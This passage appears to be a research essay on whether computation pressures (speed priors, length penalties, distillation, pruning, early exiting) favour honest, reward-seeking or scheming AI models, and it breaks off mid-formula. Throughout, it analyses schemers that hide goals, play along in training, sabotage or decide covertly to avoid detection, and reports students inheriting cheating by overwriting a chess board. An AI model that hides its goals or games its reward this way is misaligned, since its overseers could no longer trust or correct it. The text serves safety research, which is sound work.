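One of their examples is a system that has to output a path through a single long, complicated maze. A general procedure for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn, so training that favours short descriptions might produce a planner that can solve every maze, even though it only ever saw one. But reading out a list takes much less computation than searching for a path, so training that favours speed should produce the list. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that, in general, penalties on description length favour learned search, while penalties on running time favour heuristics worked out in advance.

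Some invented numbers show how the two costs trade off. Suppose a system has to respond correctly in 1,000 situations. One program is a table of 1,000 responses at 10 bits each, and it finds the right response in 1 step. The other is a planner that takes 2,000 bits to describe and 500 steps to run. If each step costs as much as s bits, the totals are:

table: 10,000 + s

planner: 2,000 + 500s

The planner has the lower total if s is below 8,000/499, or about 16. At 20 bits per step, the table's total is 10,020 bits and the planner's is 12,000.

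The comparison depends heavily on how we count time. Levin complexity adds only the logarithm of the running time, so the planner's total is about 2,009 and the table's is 10,000. The planner would have to run for more than 2^8,000 steps before its total exceeded the table's. Length penalties usually grow much faster than a logarithm, so they are closer to the first formula.

The table grows with every new situation but the planner doesn't, so the planner is favoured once there are more than about 200 + 50s situations, where s is the penalty per step in bits. That threshold is about 200 with no penalty and about 5,200 with a penalty of 100 bits per step. In this example, a speed penalty raises the number of situations needed before search is favoured, but search is always favoured if there are enough of them.

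Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about variety with a formula for how much optimisation goes into each situation:

total per situation = (P − f(x))/N + x

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can use its bits on heuristics, in which case they are divided among the situations the system faces, or on producing a system that does its own search in each situation. Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and producing a system capable of x bits of search per situation takes 10x of them. With 5 situations, pure heuristics give 200 bits per situation, while putting all the effort into search gives 100. With 50 situations, heuristics give only 20 and search still gives 100. If a limit on running time holds search to 10 bits per situation, the best total with 50 situations is 28 bits per situation,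 which combines the maximum 10 from search with 18 from heuristics.

The formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is rarely true. It also leaves out how training reaches a solution. Gradient descent makes small changes that each improve performance. Heuristics can be useful one at a time, but half a planner may be useless, so training could settle on heuristics even where a planner would have the lower total cost.

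A penalty on computation applies to search for any objective, including the intended one. An agent that works out what its user needs may take as many steps as one that works out how to fool the checker. Disfavouring explicit goals therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining behaviour is good. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates this with a simulation of spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres mostly collide with near neighbours during training, a fast program checks only for those collisions. With 100 spheres, checking four neighbours each takes 400 checks, while checking every pair takes 4,950. The fast program misses collisions once the spheres mix. The rule "check every pair" is simpler, so a preference for short descriptions would have avoided the mistake. Training data with plenty of mixing would also have prevented it.

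### Does hiding a goal take extra computation?

A planner could also have a hidden goal. Suppose a coding agent wants something its developers would reject, and writes good code in training only because it expects them to change or discard it otherwise. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a system a schemer. A schemer has to write the same code as an honest agent, but it also has to keep track of its own aim, work out that good code serves that aim, and judge when to stop pretending. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that penalising computation in training therefore disfavours deception.

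Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, posed a strict version of the problem using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates such as AND and NOT. He asked whether the circuit that performs a task with the fewest gates could have aims of its own and perform the task only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it could not. If the system always reasons its way to "yes, I should do this well", a designer could replace the reasoning with a fixed "yes". For example, if 200 of 10,000 gates only make this decision, a circuit of about 9,800 gates would do the same job and could never decide to stop.

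This argument assumes that the extra reasoning serves only the hidden goal. But an agent that models its developers in order to deceive them might use the same model to predict what they want, which helps with the task. Removing the gates that implement this model would then make performance worse. Only the gates used solely for the hidden goal are wasted, and there may be very few of them.

Christiano also points out that the parts of a computation can be so tangled that no efficient procedure could find a smaller circuit, even if one exists. He raises this as an obstacle to a proof, but it also matters for training, because gradient descent can't remove waste that it has no practical way of finding.

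### A fast learner can find a slow deceiver

Hubinger proposed a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture. *Musings on the Speed Prior* explains that a fast search for a program doesn't necessarily find a fast program.

The counterexample starts with a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit able to handle them all has to learn, searching for a policy for each task and then running it. Suppose this search finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. Combine the collection into a single task, in which the circuit faces one of the original tasks at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is still the one that learns, so it will sometimes run a deceptive policy.

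The smallest circuit would learn only if learning took fewer gates than the alternatives. If a learning procedure takes a million gates and a direct solution takes 2,000 gates per task, the circuit that learns is smaller when there are more than 500 tasks. But tasks often have common structure, and a well-designed set of rules could use it without learning anything new. The number of tasks needed to make the learning circuit smaller might then be much higher.

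The other assumption is that the search finds a deceiver. Hubinger argues that quick searches tend to find programs that are easy to specify, and that such programs are likely to be deceptive. Speed pressure on the search and the resulting program combined need not prevent this. Suppose a quick search takes 900 operations and finds a deceiver that runs in 110, while a more thorough search takes 950 and finds an honest policy that runs in 100. The deceiver is slower than the honest policy, but finding and running it takes 1,010 operations in total, compared with 1,050 for the honest policy.

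The counterexample shows that a preference for efficient systems doesn't guarantee a preference for efficient policies inside them. It doesn't show that deceivers are likely. It doesn't depend on what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other flaw a learned policy might have. It wouldn't apply to a system trained only on narrow tasks, with no need to learn while it runs.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

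A training process's prior is its preference among solutions that perform equally well. In real training, the prior is unlikely to favour speed alone. An extreme preference for speed produces a table of memorised answers, and an extreme preference for simplicity may produce a slow planner. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a suitable combination of the two would favour honest systems.

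The essay compares three programs. The honest one stores a good proxy for what training rewards and pursues it. The slow deceiver stores only a simple aim of its own, so on every task it has to work out again that it should perform well and what that means. The fast deceiver stores both the proxy and its own aim, and a check for whether training is over. It might look for the published factors of a number that nobody could factor during training.

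With invented numbers, and leaving out the planning ability and general knowledge that all three need, the costs might be:

| Program | Description | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 300 bits | 1 |
| Slow deceiver | 50 bits | 200 |
| Fast deceiver | 360 bits | 6 |

The honest program beats the fast deceiver on both measures. It beats the slow deceiver if the penalty per step is more than about 1.3 bits, because the slow deceiver is 250 bits shorter but takes 199 more steps.

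The answer therefore depends on whether storing a fact takes less computation than working it out. The essay argues that it probably does, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. The essay also points to chess programs, where a few years of improvement in human-written heuristics can save an exponential amount of computation. This suggests that heuristics are valuable, but programmers wrote them, and such knowledge may be easier or harder to store through gradient descent.

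The argument also assumes that the slow deceiver starts from scratch on every task. If it can keep notes between tasks, it might spend 200 steps on the first of 100 tasks and 1 step on each of the others, averaging about 3 steps per task. It would then beat the honest program unless the penalty per step exceeded about 126 bits. The essay concedes that speed priors may have no effect on systems with memory across tasks, and recommends avoiding such memory. That advice would be hard to apply to agents that keep records of earlier work.

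To apply a speed prior, the essay suggests giving a network few rounds of computation at first, and allowing more only if it can't do the task. The honest program should become good enough first, because it needs less time. *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that models barely large enough to fit their training data often do especially badly on new data. If speed is measured by total size, the method could stop at such a model. Limiting depth may be safer, since networks with quite different ratios of depth to width can perform equally well.

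Even if the recipe worked, "honest" would only mean that the system doesn't hide a separate aim. Its stored proxy could still lead to the wrong behaviour in new situations, and according to the essay, training should favour the simplest proxy that works. A speed cost could reduce deception without making the system pursue what its developers intended.

### How much computation would a schemer need?

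Carlsmith tries to estimate how much computation a schemer would lose and how many parameters it might save by having a simpler goal. If a network can perform nearly 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer must spend ten of them deciding to play along before it can start on the task, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. For the saving, Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of a large model's parameters. Because this saving is so small, he expects the schemer's speed disadvantage to be larger than its simplicity advantage.

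But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because they refer to different resources. They should be compared by how much each would improve performance if the model could use it for the task. A model short of parameters but with time to spare would gain more from the smaller percentage. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and notes that a schemer might reason in parallel with its ordinary work or remember its decision instead of making it again.

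Carlsmith suggests that once a scheming model has stored the conclusion "do well in training", training might preserve that conclusion and remove the hidden aim that first led to it. The model would then be left with only a habit or goal of doing well.

How much extra computation a schemer needs also depends on what it does. Deciding to play along may take little. Distinguishing a real opportunity to escape from a trap set by the developers is harder, and the schemer might need to check repeatedly. Sabotaging its work while still under supervision takes even more computation, because it has to prepare excuses and keep them consistent. A speed penalty should therefore count most against schemers that actively cause harm during training, and least against those that wait for an obvious opportunity.

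Carlsmith considers a related disadvantage that depends less on the number of steps. Someone who loves stacking bricks may be better at it than someone equally clever who does it only for money, because of the small tastes and habits that come with the interest. Similarly, a model built around task-specific heuristics might outperform one that reasons from a distant aim. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight because it relies heavily on an analogy with people.

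He concludes that differences of 0.1% or less may be too small to matter next to larger influences, such as when the developers stop training. He calls this room for small inefficiencies "slack". The more slack there is, the less we can predict a system's goals from a speed penalty.

### Networks that take the same time on every input

A more basic objection is that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, rather than choosing among programs of different lengths and running times. A network with 100 layers uses all of them to produce each token, however easy the token is. If a schemer does its extra reasoning in layers that would otherwise do nothing useful, it takes no longer than an honest system. On this view, arguments about tables, planners and smallest circuits don't apply to deep learning.

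The objection is correct about running time, but extra reasoning can still displace useful work. If a task needs 95 steps in sequence and hidden deliberation needs 10 more, a network that allows only 100 can't do one after the other, so the schemer would perform worse and earn less reward. If the task needs only 60 steps, both fit and the deliberation doesn't reduce performance. The speed argument is therefore stronger for tasks that need nearly all the steps a network allows.

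A fixed network might also favour small computations, even when they save no time. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's result. Jacot defines a measure of complexity that gives more weight to parameters with a larger effect on the output. A network that scores low on this measure would produce nearly the same output with most of its connections deleted, so a small circuit can approximate it. Jacot also proves a partial converse, that low-complexity networks can represent functions that small circuits can approximate.

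The measure matches circuit size only loosely. Minimising it guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible, so if 1,000 gates would be enough, the result could have a million. More importantly, Jacot has not proved that gradient descent minimises the measure, and leaves such a proof as a future goal.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes another way such a bias could arise. It cites a proof that, in wide networks, unusually large regions of parameter space correspond to functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Training that starts from random parameters may therefore be more likely to find those functions. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, so this too would favour small computations. The paper treats the strength of the bias in real systems as an open question.

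A preference for small circuits differs from a preference for speed. These circuits have no loops, so a planner that runs for 500 steps needs a separate set of gates for each step. Compared with a table of 10,000 gates, the planner is larger if each step takes 50 gates (25,000 in total) and smaller if each step takes 10 (5,000 in total). Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a planner. This looks doubtful for the smallest circuit when situations are extremely varied, because the table keeps growing, although a clever set of heuristics might be smaller than both the table and the planner.

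### Does written reasoning bring back a speed cost?

A chain of thought makes running time variable again, because every token requires another pass through the network. A model that writes 20,000 tokens does far more computation than one that writes 200. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* calls chain-of-thought transformers a step towards general-purpose computers, because the text serves as external memory.

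But if the reward depends only on the answer, training doesn't penalise a model for reasoning longer within its token limit. Written reasoning may even favour search, because it lets the model continue a computation that wouldn't fit into a single pass. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that systems able to save intermediate results would be more likely to learn search. Training a model to reason at length therefore loosens a limit on computation, which a length penalty partly restores.

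Hiding a goal could still reduce reward only slightly. If a schemer writes an extra 20 tokens about why it should cooperate, in answers of about 2,000 tokens, it loses only about 0.004 of its reward, as in the earlier example of a 20-token disclosure. Even in all-correct groups, where rescaling cancels α, the extra text lowers the advantage by only about 0.04, because ordinary variation in length, at 500 tokens, is 25 times as large. If half of the answers included the extra text, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 10,000 answers in total. A large training run could include that many, so even small penalties can sometimes affect what a model learns. But the run would also need to include similar answers without the extra text for training to reinforce instead.

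A length penalty also applies only to computation that the model writes down, so a schemer that can make its decision within the network's layers avoids it. The penalty could then favour unwritten scheming over written scheming, which would make the hidden goal harder to detect without making it less likely. Carlsmith mentions time pressure and readable written planning together as possible ways to disfavour schemers, but they could work against each other if the time pressure is a length penalty.

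### Different motives, same reward

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris set out in December 2025, covers more possibilities than the earlier comparisons between honest systems and deceivers or between planners and tables. It treats an AI system as a mixture of patterns of thought that compete for influence over its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to highly rewarded behaviour. Under this model, predicting which motives will survive means working out what each would make the system do and whether that behaviour would strengthen the motive.

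Systems with different motives can earn equally high reward in training. A reward-seeker passes the tests in a coding task because it wants reward. A schemer passes them because it wants influence after training, and high reward is a way to get it. A third kind of system has several motives, each tied to a context, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the judge when it chats. If all three always get the highest possible reward, they can't be told apart by reward alone. A system that pursues what its developers intended may do slightly worse, because a flawed checker sometimes rewards something else.

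Any preference for speed or simplicity could then decide between them. A reward-seeker doesn't need the schemer's extra step from long-term aim to reward. A bundle doesn't need to think about reward at all, since each motive points directly to something in its own context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that develops the model further, adds that a schemer needs some way to stop seeking reward if this no longer serves its aim. Training may never use that mechanism, so it could degrade and leave a reward-seeker. However, the essay notes that a system can store most of its reasoning about how to get reward instead of repeating it before every action.

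Bundles of heuristics lack a suitable motive in new situations. An invented example shows how this weakness interacts with a length penalty. Suppose every system succeeds 95% of the time, except the bundle on unfamiliar tasks, where it succeeds only 40% of the time. Success adds 1 to the reward, and each token subtracts 0.001 whether or not the system succeeds.

| System | Tokens | Average reward, familiar tasks | Average reward, unfamiliar tasks |
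|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle of motives | 100 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Reward-seeker | 130 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Schemer | 150 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bundle earns more than the reward-seeker if fewer than about 5.5% of training tasks are unfamiliar. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold to about 11%, and without a penalty the bundle can at best tie. As in the comparison of the table and the planner, a penalty on computation favours context-bound rules, while variety in the training tasks favours a general aim.

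The schemer comes last only because the example assumes that it writes 20 more tokens than the reward-seeker. If it had stored its decision to cooperate, it would earn the same reward as the reward-seeker. The systems could also overlap, since a schemer could use fast heuristics for routine work and reason about its aim only when something unusual happened.

### A prior or part of the reward?

These arguments treat speed either as a cost that lowers a model's reward or as an extra criterion that training applies in addition to reward, a distinction Carlsmith draws. A length penalty is clearly a cost. If gradient descent tended to find short computations even when longer ones would earn as much reward, that tendency would be an extra criterion, or prior. Some readers of the behavioural selection model doubt that speed can be a prior, because they think slow thinking can count against a motive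 only if it leads to less reward.

If they are right, pressure for speed exists only where something in training creates it, such as a length penalty or a task that uses the network's full depth. Developers can adjust this pressure, and it trades off directly against success at the task. A length penalty would favour bundles of heuristics on familiar tasks, and reward-seekers over schemers that write out their reasons. It would have no direct effect on a schemer that decides without writing out its reasons or has stored its decision.

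If speed is also a prior, training somewhat favours short computations even without a penalty. That preference could apply to computation inside the layers, which a length penalty doesn't measure. It would matter most between motives that earn the same reward, and a large enough difference in reward could override it. Adding a length penalty would strengthen the pressure against written deliberation but might leave the prior unchanged. An experiment that varied only the length penalty could therefore find no change in hidden goals even if a speed prior were shaping them.

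Researchers could use mazes to test the part of the theory about heuristics and search. They could train language models to write out routes through different numbers of mazes, with and without a length penalty, and then test them on new mazes. If the theory is right, models trained with the penalty should need more training mazes before they learn to search. The researchers would also have to check that the penalised models had enough tokens to search, since a model that had learned to search but ran out of tokens would look like one that had memorised routes.

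Testing for hidden motives is harder. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should take the reward even if this reveals its motive, while a schemer that wants to be deployed should decline. If copies trained with a length penalty took the reward more often than copies trained without one, the penalty might have favoured reward-seeking over scheming. But a reward-seeker might decline if it didn't believe the offer, and a model trained to think briefly might misunderstand it.

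## What do distillation, pruning and early exiting keep or lose?

A length penalty reduces the compute a model uses by changing which rollouts earn reward. Developers can also reduce compute after training by copying the model into a smaller one, deleting some of its parameters, or stopping its computation early. These methods start from a model that already has whatever goals it acquired in training, so the question is which of those goals remain.

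### Learning from a teacher's near misses

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers also carry information. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a small chance of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of being a carrot.

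The teacher first gives each possible answer a score, z. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = exp(z/T) ÷ sum of exp(z/T) over all answers

T is the temperature, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. With invented scores for the BMW photograph, the teacher's probabilities are:

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
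|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The student calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher, student at T) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1)

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target. The first term rewards the student for matching the teacher's probabilities, and the second for predicting the correct label. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second term.

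Two students could both give BMW a score of 6 while one of them has the scores for garbage truck and carrot the wrong way round. This mistake barely affects the cross-entropy with the correct answer, which is about 0.05 for both students, but it raises the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities at T = 3 from 0.83 to 0.99.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities for each digit. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on images of other digits.

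*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes student language models that imitate text sampled from a teacher model, match the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, or write their own rollouts and learn from the teacher's probabilities for those.

All of these methods make the student's outputs resemble the teacher's on the training prompts, but many different goals could produce those outputs. For example, a coding agent's goal might be to pass tests, but if the tests in the training data are strict enough, its transcripts will contain only honest work. We might expect a student trained on those transcripts to learn to do honest work but learn nothing about the teacher's goal.

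### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this expectation can be wrong. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, without ever seeing the instruction. The trait passed on only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

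Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training loss.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. The strength of its preference for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a by 1, which also shifts its numbers by 1. A student with the same starting parameters has to raise a + b by 1 to match those numbers. Gradient descent does this by raising each parameter by 0.5, so the student acquires half of the teacher's added preference for owls. In a student from another base model, the numbers might depend on b − a instead. Matching the same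 shift would then lower a by 0.5 and weaken the student's preference for owls.

A favourite animal is far from being a goal, and the preference can depend so heavily on the opening lines of a prompt that it looks more like a habit. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model that named wolves in 50.4% of its responses when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

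Dubiński and colleagues tested a more serious trait. They put a model in a chess environment where it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They made the teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, a technique called steering, and then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on those sequences cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

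The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which reveal more than ordinary text does. Dubiński and colleagues tested the students only in the environment used to steer the teacher. The students may have acquired a goal of winning by any means, or just a tendency to cheat in this game. Testing them on a different task with a different way to cheat would help distinguish the two.

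A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training on a teacher's outputs raised the probability of thirty colours, cities or animals. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green. If goals pass on in the same way, checking a student only for the teacher's exact goal could miss a similar one.

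### Does limiting the student help?

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition. This addition can change each layer in only a few directions, and the number of directions is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at middle ranks and not at all when they trained every parameter. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA.

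In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the peak at middle ranks to the use of the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Penalising large parameter changes also increased transfer in high-rank students.

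Feng and colleagues suggest that learning to love cats is a simple change that accounts for the whole dataset, whereas memorising the sequences requires a more complicated change. If so, limiting how much a student can change would favour the trait. This resembles the simplicity bias that leads image networks to rely on a single easy feature. The explanation is a hypothesis, partly because fully trained students acquired the trait without learning an especially simple update.

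LoRA doesn't make the finished model smaller or faster, so it isn't a form of efficiency pressure in the sense used here. But the result is evidence against the assumption that a more constrained student picks up less from its teacher.

Skills can also pass on in this way, even when all of a model's parameters are trained. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a teacher trained on code choose between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket". They picked prompts on which the shared base model was almost evenly split, so that even a slight effect of the coding training could change the choice. A student trained on 5,664 of these choices solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test, while students trained with the pairing of words and prompts scrambled solved 45.9%. When all parameters were trained in both teacher and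 student, the gain was 4.7 percentage points.

But subliminal learning doesn't always work. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that giving the teacher its trait through a prompt led to meaningful transfer in only one of four models. A more complex trait, the belief that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer.

### Smaller students from other families

A student model distilled to save computation is usually smaller than its teacher, so it can't start from the teacher's exact parameters. Judging by the toy model, hidden traits should then pass on less reliably. One experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports this. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8% in a student with the same base model. In a student from another model family, accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

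*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) nevertheless found that a tendency could pass from a 32-billion-parameter teacher to students of about 8 billion parameters with different base models. Tang and Yen trained one copy of the teacher to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of an objective, and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science questions, and the students learned only from correct answers.

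The researchers tested the students on scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a student inherits a goal, because the scenarios look nothing like science questions and the tendency concerns which outcomes matter. But two tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the teachers, so the transfer didn't extend to every kind of safety behaviour. Transfer was also weaker from a Mistral teacher, and Granite hardly changed.

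The science answers carried information about the teacher's attitude to harm, although a reader would struggle to see it. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have produced different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the students shrank by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Distillation can also weaken tendencies that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's harmless answers can make the student less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts 10.5% of the time, versus 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models. However, the distilled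 models leaked less private information.

None of these experiments varied the student's size while keeping the teacher, data and base model family the same. They show what imitation can pass on, but not whether having fewer parameters makes a student more likely to keep or lose a goal.

### Leaving an ability behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the developer wants the student to lose an ability. Unlearning is training that suppresses an unwanted ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The ability usually remains in the parameters, and a little further training brings it back.

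The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs in both languages. The first student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the second started from random parameters. Both students came to behave almost exactly like the oracle. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean, the first student relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

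A fresh student also acquired little of the unwanted ability, Korean, from a bilingual teacher that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The student copied the teacher's English and its failure at Korean, but then relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did. Arithmetic experiments, with multiplication and division as the unwanted abilities, gave similar results.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the teacher and repairing it through distillation:

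student's starting parameters = (1 − α) × teacher's parameters + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α = 0, and from random parameters when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair require more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the protection against relearning that comes from retraining on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. On a more realistic test involving hazardous knowledge, it also slowed relearning, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% and was not clearly better than other methods.

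These results differ from subliminal learning, where students acquired a trait that their training data didn't appear to show, probably because the students had different starting points. A student that shares the teacher's starting parameters tends to change in the same direction as the teacher did, even when it imitates something unrelated. A fresh student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. The teacher's suppressed Korean ability had little effect on its outputs, so the fresh student had little to copy. Tang and Yen's student models didn't share the teacher's base model either, but the teacher's attitude to harm did affect its outputs, so the students could learn it from them.

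By the same reasoning, a newly initialized student should usually lose a hidden goal that never affects what the teacher writes on the training prompts, but it might keep a goal that does affect it. This is still a prediction, because Lee and colleagues measured how quickly an ability returned, not whether a goal survived.

Researchers could test whether distillation passes on a goal that the training data doesn't show, using a coding agent that exploits weak tests whenever it can. They would keep only its transcripts from tasks with strict tests, where it worked honestly, and use them to train a copy of its base model and a model from another family. For each of these students, they would train a matching control on an honest agent's transcripts. All the students would then face a weak test of an unfamiliar kind. If only the student with the shared base model cheated more than its control,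 the goal would probably have passed through the shared parameters and not through anything visible in the transcripts.

### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes parameters by setting them to zero. The simplest method removes the parameters closest to zero. A newer method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each parameter by the typical size of the input it acts on, and removes the parameters with the smallest products. A parameter of 0.1 that acts on inputs of about 20 scores 2, and a parameter of 0.5 that acts on inputs of about 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 parameter before the 0.1 parameter, while the simplest method would remove the 0.1 parameter first.

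In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues gradually pruned networks while training them to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained thirty networks at each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

| Parameters removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
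| None | 76.7% | – |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and concentrated in fewer classes. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning mainly hurts performance on rare cases. Storing parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of deleting them did less damage, affecting 119 to 144 classes.

On some images, pruned networks usually gave a different answer from unpruned ones. These images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. People who reviewed a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changes were therefore just different guesses about unclear images.

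Average accuracy can hide a serious loss on rare cases. If such cases make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%, the overall score drops by only half a percentage point. An agent could stop checking web pages for hidden instructions with little change in its average score, because the check matters on so few pages.

Recent tests on language models show a similar problem with safety. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked models questions about people that gave too little information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown". Pruning half of Mistral-7B's parameters with the Wanda method raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 3.5%, but it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 28% to 52%. In two other models, the same amount of pruning left that share almost unchanged.

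At 70% pruning, the models gave a stereotyped answer at least once in five attempts on 48% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn one before. Rath and Maliakkal describe this as new bias, but a model that guessed independently among three options would do the same on 87% of the questions. The pruned Gemma model answered much like a guessing model, choosing "unknown" and the stereotyped answer about a third of the time each. Mistral's results at the milder setting are better evidence of a shift towards stereotypes, because it chose the stereotyped answer 52% of the time, well above chance.

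Pruning may not reduce storage or response time. Rath and Maliakkal measured no reduction in either, because the hardware they used still stored and multiplied the weights that pruning had set to zero.

Pruning can make a model's refusals break down suddenly. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp change in refusals between 30% and 50% pruning, while storing the model in 4-bit form preserved them better. The study separated harmful answers from incoherent ones, which matters because a model that writes nonsense has not become more willing to help with a crime.

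Researchers disagree about whether safety depends on a few parts of a network. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that removing as little as 3% of parameters can compromise safety, and its method keeps refusal rates higher by protecting the relevant parts. In the vision-language model, however, removing thirty supposedly critical components reduced refusals no more than removing random ones did. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead deletes parameters linked to unsafe answers. Deleting 3% of parameters at once made the model much less useful, but deleting them gradually balanced safety and usefulness better.

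Pruning a finished model, as Rath and Maliakkal did, involves no reward or further learning, so it can't teach the model to pursue something new, but it can change which of the model's existing tendencies controls its behaviour. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost its ability to recognise them, or a habit of declining them, while still steering towards the same outcomes. Pruning during training, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, lets the remaining parameters adapt and could in principle favour different strategies.

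### Networks that pay for each step

In some early-exit designs, the network learns when to stop and pays for every step. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network process the same input several times before answering. After each pass, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops when these values add up to at least 0.99. Training minimises:

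total loss = prediction loss + τ × (N + R), with N + R summed over all inputs

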